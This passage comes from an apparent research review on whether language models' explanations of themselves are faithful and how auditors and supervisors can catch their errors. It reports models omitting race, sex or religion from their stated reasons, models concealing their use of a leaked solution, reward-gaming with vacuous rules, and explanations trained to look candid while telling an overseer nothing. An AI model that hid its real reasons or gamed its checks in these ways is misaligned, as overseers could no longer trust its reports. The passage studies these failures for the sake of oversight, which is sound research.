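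In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that models leave forbidden factors unmentioned. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared how often each model accepted each version. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in a consistent direction and the model cited it in its chain of thought in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

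In hiring, five of the seven models favored women and five favored applicants with names that sounded Black, usually without citing gender or race. The effects were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points. When two loan applications differed only in a single sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

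The two studies may have found different results because they gave the models different tasks. Sex and race help predict incomes in the 1994 census, so it isn't improper for a model to cite them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the pay gap. But a model that explains a hiring decision by the applicant's sex admits to something improper, so its training may discourage such explanations. Nobody has tested this possibility by giving the same models both kinds of task.

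Arcuschin and colleagues may also have missed some cases. They counted a factor as cited even if the model mentioned it only to dismiss it, as when xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast called demographic details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that falsely denied using a factor could therefore pass their test. Their results don't establish that the models were unfair, since a swapped name can suggest more than sex or ethnicity, and some unmentioned factors may be legitimate.

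### Explanations built to mislead

Some explanations are designed to mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how people respond to such explanations. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

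The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. Its if-then rules used race and gender and ignored both of the facts that the students wanted it to use. The researchers also wrote three explanations of the model that were easier to accept. Each was another list of if-then rules that closely imitated the model's decisions. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

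| What participants saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

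All the participants judged the same model, and the explanations matched its decisions about equally well. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, and their written reasons confirm this. This happened even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

There were only about ten people in each group, so 9.1% presumably means one person out of eleven. The gap between 9% and 88% is still far too large to be chance, though the gap between 70% and 88% could be. The study shows how people respond when an explanation leaves out a forbidden factor, but not how often a chatbot's explanations do so, because these explanations didn't come from a language model.

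An explanation can leave out race and still match 98% of decisions because other facts about a defendant correlate with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose a permitted feature $x_1$ and a forbidden feature $x_2$ always have the same value in the data. The model $B$ and the explanation $E$ are

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$$

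The model uses only the forbidden feature, but the explanation, which uses only the permitted one, gives the same output in every real case. Their outputs differ only if someone changes $x_2$ without changing $x_1$, which never happens in the data.

This shows a weakness in judging explanations by how well they predict a model, since $E$ predicts the model perfectly on real cases. Tests on realistic inputs, like those of Mayne and colleagues, avoid absurd combinations of features, but they also tend to preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict well. An auditor sometimes needs an unusual input to separate two features that normally go together.

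Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the other six students a tool that let them ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that auditors do better when they can choose the questions.

### Asking a model what would change its decision

An auditor can also ask the model what would have changed its answer, which the person affected by a decision often wants to know too. For example, a model might classify a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and claim that it would have said "low risk" at 110. If such claims were accurate, they would be very useful. *XAudit* (2022) found that counterfactual explanations greatly help an auditor test whether a simple linear classifier depends on a given feature.

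Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that language models often get these claims wrong. They tested seven models on three prediction tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four features each. The tasks were small enough that they could collect a model's answer for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would change, and looked up what it had answered for the revised input.

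To measure the size of a revision, the researchers took the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averaged over all $p$ features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

The overshoot is the size of the model's revision minus the size of the smallest revision that would have worked. In one condition, the model could make any change. In the other, the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

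| Task | Any change: answer flipped | Any change: average overshoot | Smallest change: answer flipped | Smallest change: exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 14% |

When free to make any change, the models nearly always flipped their answer, but they changed the features far more than necessary. With four features, an overshoot of 0.36 is like needlessly moving one feature across its whole range and another across almost half of its range. When OpenAI's o3 had to revise a house's features so that it would value the house at more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house the task allowed. That choice reveals almost nothing about where o3's valuation crosses $1.5 million.

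When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, and their answer stayed the same. Even o3, which flipped its answer every time in the first condition, did so in only 32 to 50% of cases in this one.

The patient with high blood pressure could lose out either way. If the model's answer changes at 125 but it told him 110, he will aim for a much harder target than he needs. If he asks for the smallest change and the model names 130, he may get there and find that the model still classifies him as high risk. A rejected loan applicant could likewise spend a year paying off debt as the model suggested and be rejected again.

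An auditor can't tell which factor mattered when a revision changes many at once. If the model changes a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol together, the flipped answer doesn't show whether sex played any part. A small revision to blood pressure alone usually doesn't flip the answer, so it can't show that blood pressure was decisive or that sex was irrelevant, even though it looks more informative.

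Unstable answers were not the main problem, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four inputs.

A likelier cause is that the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. Thirty chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 included no reasoning about how it would answer the revised question, and many read as though some other model would make the decision. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The newest of the seven models, o3, dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. The tasks were also much simpler than real lending or medical decisions, where the smallest change is harder to find.

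### How many paired tests an auditor needs

Auditors can avoid relying on the model's account by changing the forbidden factor themselves and comparing the two answers. Suppose that swapping the applicant's sex changes the answer in a share $p$ of cases. If the auditor tests $n$ randomly chosen cases, the chance that none of the answers changes is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one change is

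$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For this to reach 95%, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This comes to 42 paired tests if the swap changes 7% of answers, 99 if it changes 3%, and 299 if it changes 1%. Each test takes two queries, so 299 tests take only 598. If all 299 produce no change, the auditor can be 95% confident that the swap changes fewer than 1% of answers in cases like these, but no number of tests can prove that it changes none.

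Reading explanations can't offer a similar guarantee. Let $a$ be the chance that an explanation leaves out sex when the model does use it, and $b$ the chance when it doesn't. After reading $n$ explanations that all leave out sex, the auditor should update the odds that the model uses it as follows (treating the explanations as independent):

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

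If the model never mentions sex in either case, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many explanations the auditor reads.

Reading a model's explanations is a slow way to find a factor that the model mentions only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the loan cases where religion changed its decision. Suppose such cases make up 5% of all applications, and the model doesn't mention religion as a reason in the rest. Then religion would appear as a reason in about 0.6% of explanations, and an auditor would have to read about 480 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With paired tests, the auditor would need only 59 to have the same chance of seeing a changed decision.

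Auditors might also look for contradictions between explanations. That can expose a dishonest company, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that it may take an enormous number of queries when each input has many features.

One changed answer is still weak evidence of bias, because language models sometimes change their answers for no reason. The auditor also has to check whether the changes mostly go one way. Suppose the model accepts only the woman in 5 out of 100 pairs and only the man in 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The same proportions in 1,000 pairs would give a split of 50 to 20, which would almost never occur by chance. Testing 42 or 299 pairs is therefore enough to find a first changed answer but not to prove a consistent bias. Arcuschin and colleagues had between 766 and 2,500 applications available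 for each factor.

Paired tests have limits too. The swap has to change the forbidden factor and nothing else, which is hard to do. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test because the altered applications also differed in other ways. A model can also pass every paired test and still disadvantage women, for example by penalizing career breaks, which are more common among women. To detect this disadvantage, an auditor has to compare decision rates between groups.

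An auditor can use a model's explanations to help decide what to test, but shouldn't rely on them alone. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a question in which Helen does badly on math problems in a job interview and John does well. Asked who is good at math, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". It reported that gender had no importance, although tests showed that its answer depended on gender. An auditor who tested each factor in proportion to its reported importance would have skipped gender. The paper's remedy is to give every factor a minimum chance of being tested, whatever the model reports.

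## How explanations affect the anticipation of errors

The supervisor of a system in use has to keep up with its outputs as they arrive, while an auditor can test a system before anyone relies on it. The supervisor cannot check every output, so they must choose which ones to check before knowing which are wrong.

To choose well, the supervisor needs to know the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2019) distinguish this from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. They imagine a medical model that gives bad recommendations for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can override the model for those patients and rely on it for everyone else.

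### How a false rule misplaces the error boundary

A reader who infers a rule from a self-explanation must still work out where that rule would give wrong answers. If the model answers $M(x)$ on input $x$, the reader predicts it will answer $h_e(x)$, and the right answer is $t(x)$, then the model errs when $M(x) \ne t(x)$, but the reader expects an error when $h_e(x) \ne t(x)$.

If there are only two possible answers, a reader who knows the right one misjudges whether the model will err on exactly the inputs where they mispredict its answer. At a simulation precision of 80%, this happens on a fifth of the inputs where the explanation seemed to make the model's answer predictable. With more than two possible answers, a reader who mispredicts the answer may still be right that the model will err, because they may expect one wrong answer and get another.

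Suppose a company requires a manager's signature on every invoice above $1,000, and the model that approves its invoices truthfully cites the signature when explaining several approvals. If the model also approves unsigned invoices above that amount from regular suppliers, a supervisor who concludes from the explanations that it always enforces the rule will see no reason to check those suppliers' invoices, where all the errors are.

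### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that checking an invoice costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 20, and that a check always finds the error. If the chance of an error is $p$, skipping the check costs $20p$ on average, so checking pays when

$$20p > 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 5\%$$

Suppose 7% of regular suppliers' invoices contain an error, but the neat explanations lower the supervisor's estimate to 2%, so the supervisor stops checking these invoices. Over 1,000 invoices, this saves 1,000 in checks but lets through 70 errors that cost 1,400, leaving the company 400 worse off.

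An odd explanation can cause the opposite mistake, leading a supervisor to expect too many errors. Suppose the true chance of an error is 2%, but the model justifies a correct approval by citing the supplier's logo, and the supervisor's estimate rises to 7%. If the supervisor therefore checks 1,000 invoices, the checks cost 1,000 and prevent 20 errors worth 400 in total, which wastes 600.

With these numbers, needless checks are the worse mistake, but they are also easier to notice. A supervisor who checks will see that 98 invoices in 100 are fine, while one who has stopped checking won't notice any errors until one causes trouble. Checking a random sample of 100 invoices would help the second supervisor, because it would turn up about 7 errors instead of the expected 2.

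The size of the supervisor's misjudgment matters less than whether it crosses the 5% threshold. An explanation that lowers the estimated chance of error from 30% to 10% distorts it far more than one that lowers it from 7% to 2%, but only the second changes the supervisor's decision, because checking is still worthwhile at 10% and not at 2%.

### Learning an error boundary from outcomes

The experiments closest to this example don't use self-explanations. Bansal and colleagues studied people who learned a simulated system's error boundary only from the outcomes of their decisions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, watched objects pass along an assembly line and judged whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the workers could either accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right one.

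Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, while pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid when the chance of an error was below 20%:

$$4(1-p) - 16p > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p < 20\%$$

The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers couldn't learn to do the job themselves and could only learn to tell when Marvin was wrong.

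On average, the workers learned. One worker faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. After an early loss, she began to override it on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too, but she failed to override it on another small red one before she realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before about round 45.

People earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all the errors than when it took two. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Inconsistent errors were even harder to anticipate. When Marvin failed on only 70 or 85% of the objects with the error-prone features and never on other objects, people still improved over time. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, they made the right choice only about half the time and hardly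 improved.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's answer was still the better choice, but it earned only 1 cent on average instead of 4, with an occasional painful loss. The overall results may also look too good, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, and some of the discarded workers may have tried but failed to learn.

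A language model's errors are probably more like the hard case, occurring both where any rule a person could state predicts them and where it doesn't. A simple explanation is tempting then because it offers a rule that is easy to remember. The worker with the small circles also held a false rule for a while, but every mistake cost her 16 cents and prompted her to revise it, whereas the invoice supervisor gets no such correction. Bansal and colleagues make the related point that an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail.

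### Generalizing from one task to another

Supervisors also guess where a model will make mistakes from its performance on other tasks. In a survey by Vafa and colleagues covering 79 tasks, people saw a model answer one question and judged its chances of answering another correctly. The survey is evidence about how people use a model's record of right and wrong answers, not how they use its explanations of itself.

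Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why a stronger model could do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is never worse on any question, but its users may well assume that it can do all three subjects. If they give it 100 questions on each, it gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong. Users who give the first model only arithmetic get no errors.

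To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

before scaling to lie between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on recognizing errors. It corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure that it is right.

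For users who need to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. For users who need to be 99% sure, it had the worst, 0.379, but the best model, the small Alpaca 7B, scored only 0.392. At 95%, the threshold in the invoice example, all the models scored between 0.384 and 0.393.

Those differences are very small, and they rest on a sample of 500 question pairs and on beliefs that a small language model, BERT, estimated from the survey. The scaling also removes the advantage of making fewer errors. At high thresholds, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model's wrong answers, regardless of their number. Users could be slightly worse at spotting GPT-4's errors and still suffer fewer of them. The study gives a good reason to expect that a model's strengths can mislead people about its weaknesses, but only weak evidence that stronger models mislead them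 more.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used math problems on which ChatGPT's performance was unrelated to how hard people find them. Participants still expected it to struggle where a person would, and observing its performance many times did not fully correct this expectation. They over-relied on the AI less often when the researchers made it seem less human. A model's explanation of itself might increase over-reliance because it reads like a person giving reasons, but the experiment didn't test that.

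Such expectations can be harmful because a model's abilities are uneven. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) call this a "jagged technological frontier". *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) recounts their finding that access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks beyond that frontier.

People also carry their expectations from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carryover is sensible with a real model, since a model that is good at writing may well be good at planning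 too.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. If the invoice supervisor did the same, evidence that should raise the estimate from 2% to 6% would raise it only to 4%, and the checks would not resume. Here too, participants learned from outcomes and saw no explanations.

### Telling people where a system fails

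An alternative to explaining why a model gave an answer is to tell people where it tends to be wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call statements like "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" behavior descriptions.

An experiment tested descriptions of an AI's behavior with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with both the AI and the descriptions. Each person labeled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but only 2 of 5 in one group where it was weak and 1 of 5 in another. The descriptions appeared only with items from these two groups.

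Having both the AI and the descriptions raised people's accuracy by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds, compared with working alone. It made no significant difference on satellite images, which people already labeled with about 90% accuracy. But overall accuracy on the three tasks was never significantly higher than when people had the AI without the descriptions, so the study doesn't show that the descriptions produced these gains.

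The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. On reviews, people did no better on the items that came with a warning. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do with the warning. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten flagged items would have been right on seven. Evidently, people don't always act on a warning about likely errors, even when doing so is easy.

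Cabrera and colleagues did not compare behavior descriptions with explanations. Someone must also find the failures before describing them, which is one reason for interest in automated methods of discovering surprising behavior. Asking the model to predict its own failures is a poor substitute for finding them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. They were still overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

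### Showing examples of past behavior

People can also try to infer a system's weaknesses from examples. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, using a model that answers questions about images. Participants saw the model's answer for one image and predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for another. Before predicting, most groups also saw two more examples of its answers. Some of these examples used copies of the original image with an object erased, and others used real images with a different correct answer.

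| Examples shown | Predicted correctly when the model was right | Predicted correctly when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random images and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Objects erased using people's judgments of what mattered | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Objects erased using the model's own attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real images with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

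Alipour and colleagues emphasize the average, on which the real images did best. The real images raised the average only because they made people more inclined to expect a right answer, and the model was often right. They did not help at all in the cases where the model was wrong, which are the cases a supervisor who wants to catch errors should look at. Only the examples that drew on people's judgments of what mattered in the image clearly helped participants anticipate errors, and participants still missed almost half of them. Examples that drew on the model's own attention, a measure of which parts of the image it weighted most, did not help with errors either.

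None of these examples was specifically a past error. A collection of known failures might work better, but this experiment can't settle that.

### Highlighted errors and needless checks

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the invoice example, because its participants had to pay for each check. Forty-five people heard 16 French passages and read machine translations of them. Before a separate program used each translation to answer a question, participants could pay for a professional translation of any sentence.

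A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent to the professional, and a wrong answer lost 6. Eleven of the passages contained a translation error that would make the program fail. Someone who accepted every translation would have scored −6, while someone who sent every sentence to the professional would have got all the answers right but scored 0.

| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average score |
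|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcription of the French speech | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest score. People tended to replace any highlighted sentence, even if the error was irrelevant to the question. These highlights were also better than a real supervisor could expect, since the program that made them had a correct English version of the speech.

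The translation system itself produced the transcriptions, which showed the words it had recognized. That makes them somewhat closer to a self-explanation, though they give no reasons. People with transcriptions scored 3 points higher than people with no aid, a small difference with 15 people in each group. Only those with intermediate French did better with transcriptions, averaging 57 with them and 30 without. Fluent speakers averaged 54 with them and 71 without, perhaps because they read the text and listened less carefully.

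Participants improved with practice, mainly by learning to notice incomplete or unnatural sentences and signs of misheard speech. They had the most trouble learning that the system was worse on sports than on science. They could have used the topic to decide which passages to check before reading the translation, when they could not yet see any awkward wording.

### When understanding a system makes people less careful

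Explaining how a system works can coincide with worse oversight. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer one that also covered how it generates and filters suggestions. The longer video gave the researchers' description of the whole system, not a model's explanations of its own answers.

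The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. In the main study, people who had watched the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors for their length, and they accepted more flawed suggestions per word written. The researchers had expected people who understood the system to catch more of the mistakes, as a pilot study with eight people had suggested.

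The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted, how much they edited them or how many instructions they gave. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone were similar too. So the extra knowledge changed how many mistakes people let through, but didn't visibly change how they controlled the assistant.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. A simpler possibility is that the group with the short video was better at spotting grammar mistakes because 67% of its members were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on the acceptance of flawed suggestions, but with 48 people they could easily have missed one.

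If the effect is real, the longer video's content may partly explain it. The video explained that the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them, which could sound like quality control, and it did not help viewers predict which suggestions would contain mistakes. Participants in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so knowing that the assistant made mistakes was not enough to keep errors out of the letters.

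## Training models to give explanations that predict their behavior

The usual way of training chatbots rewards plausible explanations, whether or not they predict the model's behavior. Developers collect people's judgments of which answers are better, train a reward model to imitate those judgments, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. A judge can see whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but not how the model would answer other questions. When Chen and colleagues compared plausibility with simulation precision, they found almost no correlation.

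Using a reward model to guide a model can make its explanations less honest. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested models on prompts that contained the solution to the problem as a protected resource. The models did better when the solution was included, but their chains of thought seldom mentioned it. Guiding them with a reward model widened this gap between use and disclosure, presumably because a neat derivation scores higher than an admission of having looked up the answer.

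### Rewarding reasoning that helps a predictor

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's chain of thought if another model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a similar input. In the main version of their method, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of the options, and the similar input is the same question without the cue.

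One of the questions is about a woman who ate the last donut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. The model has to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "no" with that remark and "yes" without it.

During training, the model reasons about the question with the cue and answers it, and also answers the question without the cue. Another language model, the predictor, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue. It then predicts that answer again without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning becomes a positive training example if it led to a correct prediction, and a negative one otherwise.

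When the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the predictor gets the answer right. Training then makes the good reasoning $r^+$ more likely and the bad reasoning $r^-$ less likely. Leaving out a small constant, the loss for a question $x$ with answers $y^+$ and $y^-$ is

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R \log\left(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\right)$$

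The weight $R$ is 5 if the reasoning changed whether the predictor was right, in either direction, and lower if it didn't. Hase and Potts repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning about the donut and called the offense minor, but didn't say that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, that it would therefore answer "yes", and that it was changing its answer to match the user's view. It still answered "no". A reader could now predict that the model would answer "yes" when nobody stated an opinion, but the model was just as deferential as before.

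The high weight rewards the model for being swayed by the cue as well as for admitting it. This is because reasoning can correct a prediction only if the predictor would have been wrong without it, which mostly happens when the cue has swayed the model. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models, but that higher weights could increase it.

### Where the gains were large and where they shrank

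Hase and Potts tested gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models on two-option questions about general knowledge, logic, ethics and law. Cues change only a minority of answers, so a predictor that always says "the cue made no difference" would often be right. The researchers therefore used a score that gives such a predictor zero:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of swayed answers caught} \times \text{share of unswayed answers cleared}}$$

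For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 35 points on general knowledge and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. (The 35 points are points of G-mean, although the paper's abstract describes them as accuracy.) On the logic questions, the predictor caught 12% of swayed answers before training and 87% after it, with false alarms below 3%. Training also helped on cues and datasets that it had not included. Telling Qwen3-235B in its prompt how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

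The gains were much smaller for cues against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. Training Qwen3-235B on these raised its score only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

The gains were smaller still when the nearby input was an ordinary related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the model's, so that it couldn't succeed by solving the problem itself. Training raised prediction accuracy by about 2 points. On the logic questions, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. On the legal questions and one of the two ethics sets, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, and reading the reasoning helped no more than before. There was no gain on general knowledge.

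Another of their experiments suggests why. They moved the cue from the first question to the second, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect it. It had to guess which cue to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its reasoning didn't help the predictor. A professor's opinion in the prompt is an obvious influence for the model to explain. The model has much less information when it can't tell which what-if question the reader will ask, as is usually the case with an overseer. Training on cues didn't improve explanations for ordinary questions, nor did training on ordinary questions improve explanations for cues.

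### Finding the causes of surprising behavior

Planted cues are convenient because researchers know the possible cause in advance. *Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE, a method that looks for causes researchers didn't plant. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags an unexpected behavior and investigates it by rerunning the first model on edited versions of the prompt, typically 5 to 15 times. A separate judge then checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

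In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. With the names `upper` and `lower`, Gemma made errors 57% of the time, and removing the surrounding program made no real difference. Gemma evidently treated the two numbers as the limits of a range because of the parameter names.

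The researchers used these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on two tasks. In the first, the model sees its own earlier response and an edit, and predicts whether the edit would change its behavior. In the second, the model explains why it behaved as it did, and is trained to reproduce the investigator's report. The larger model served as its own investigator, so its gains can't come from copying a stronger model.

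They then tested both tasks on planted hints, which the training had not included. In half of the cases the hint had changed the model's answer, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer without it. A good explanation gives the hint as a reason only when it changed the answer. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates, averaged over two kinds of hint.

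| Task | Model | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of removing the hint | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Predict the effect of removing the hint | Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 64% | 72% |
| Explain the answer | Qwen3-8B | 52% | 51% | 62% |
| Explain the answer | Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 68% | 64% |

Training both models to predict the effect of an edit improved their predictions, including on new investigations, some of which used prompts from a different source. This skill has little direct use, because anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. Open-ended explanations would be more useful, since the model might name a cause the overseer hadn't thought of, but training improved these explanations only for the larger model.

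Before training, the explanations from the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, almost never cited a user's opinion as an influence. After training, they cited it in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the model's answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. These admissions therefore give almost no information about whether the opinion changed an answer, but someone who read a few of them would probably think the model had become candid.

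The trained explanations misled strong predictors by making confident claims that were often wrong, and the training format may have encouraged this. The models learned to reproduce reports that give measured rates, such as being right 97% of the time with neutral parameter names. An investigator gets such figures by running experiments, but a model answering a new question hasn't run any, so it may learn to write as though it had.

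The harm to strong predictors is a problem for oversight by capable people or models. A strong predictor can already work out much from the transcript, so a wrong claim can turn more correct predictions into wrong ones. The explanations did help weak predictors, so testing only with those would have made the training look successful. The researchers caution that their measures may miss some of what the models learned, because a largely correct explanation may not address the particular edit in question.

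### Training a model to state its own rules

The model learned to give the CHIVE explanations by imitation, so it was not rewarded for explanations that allowed good predictions. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the match between explanation and behavior, and had more success with a simpler kind of behavior. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had stated that it would not respond to requests involving discriminatory stereotypes, but it complied when asked to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Training can remove such a mismatch by changing either the stated rule or the behavior.

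Pres and colleagues trained a model's stated rules to match its behavior and, separately, its behavior to match its stated rules, using a jury of language models to score whether each response complied with the rule. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 new borderline requests. Changing the rules raised NSG, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that explanations deliver, from −9% to 81%. Changing the behavior made the model safer, cutting the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it lowered NSG to −29%.

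An NSG of 81% is far higher than any that Mayne and colleagues measured in models without this kind of training. But refusals are easier to predict from an explanation, because one rule can cover many requests, while each CHIVE case has its own cause.

Models also tended to exploit a loophole in the reward by giving the principle "be safe" for every situation. Almost any response satisfies that principle, so an overseer cannot use it to predict when the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues countered this by making the model state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The training data must also include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so its training data could not distinguish a precise rule about refusal from a vague one.

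### Does a model know more about itself than others can learn?

If models have privileged access to their own workings, training could teach them to report things about themselves that no outside observer can detect. Otherwise, an overseer might do as well with explanations from an independent model, which would not be defending its own behavior.

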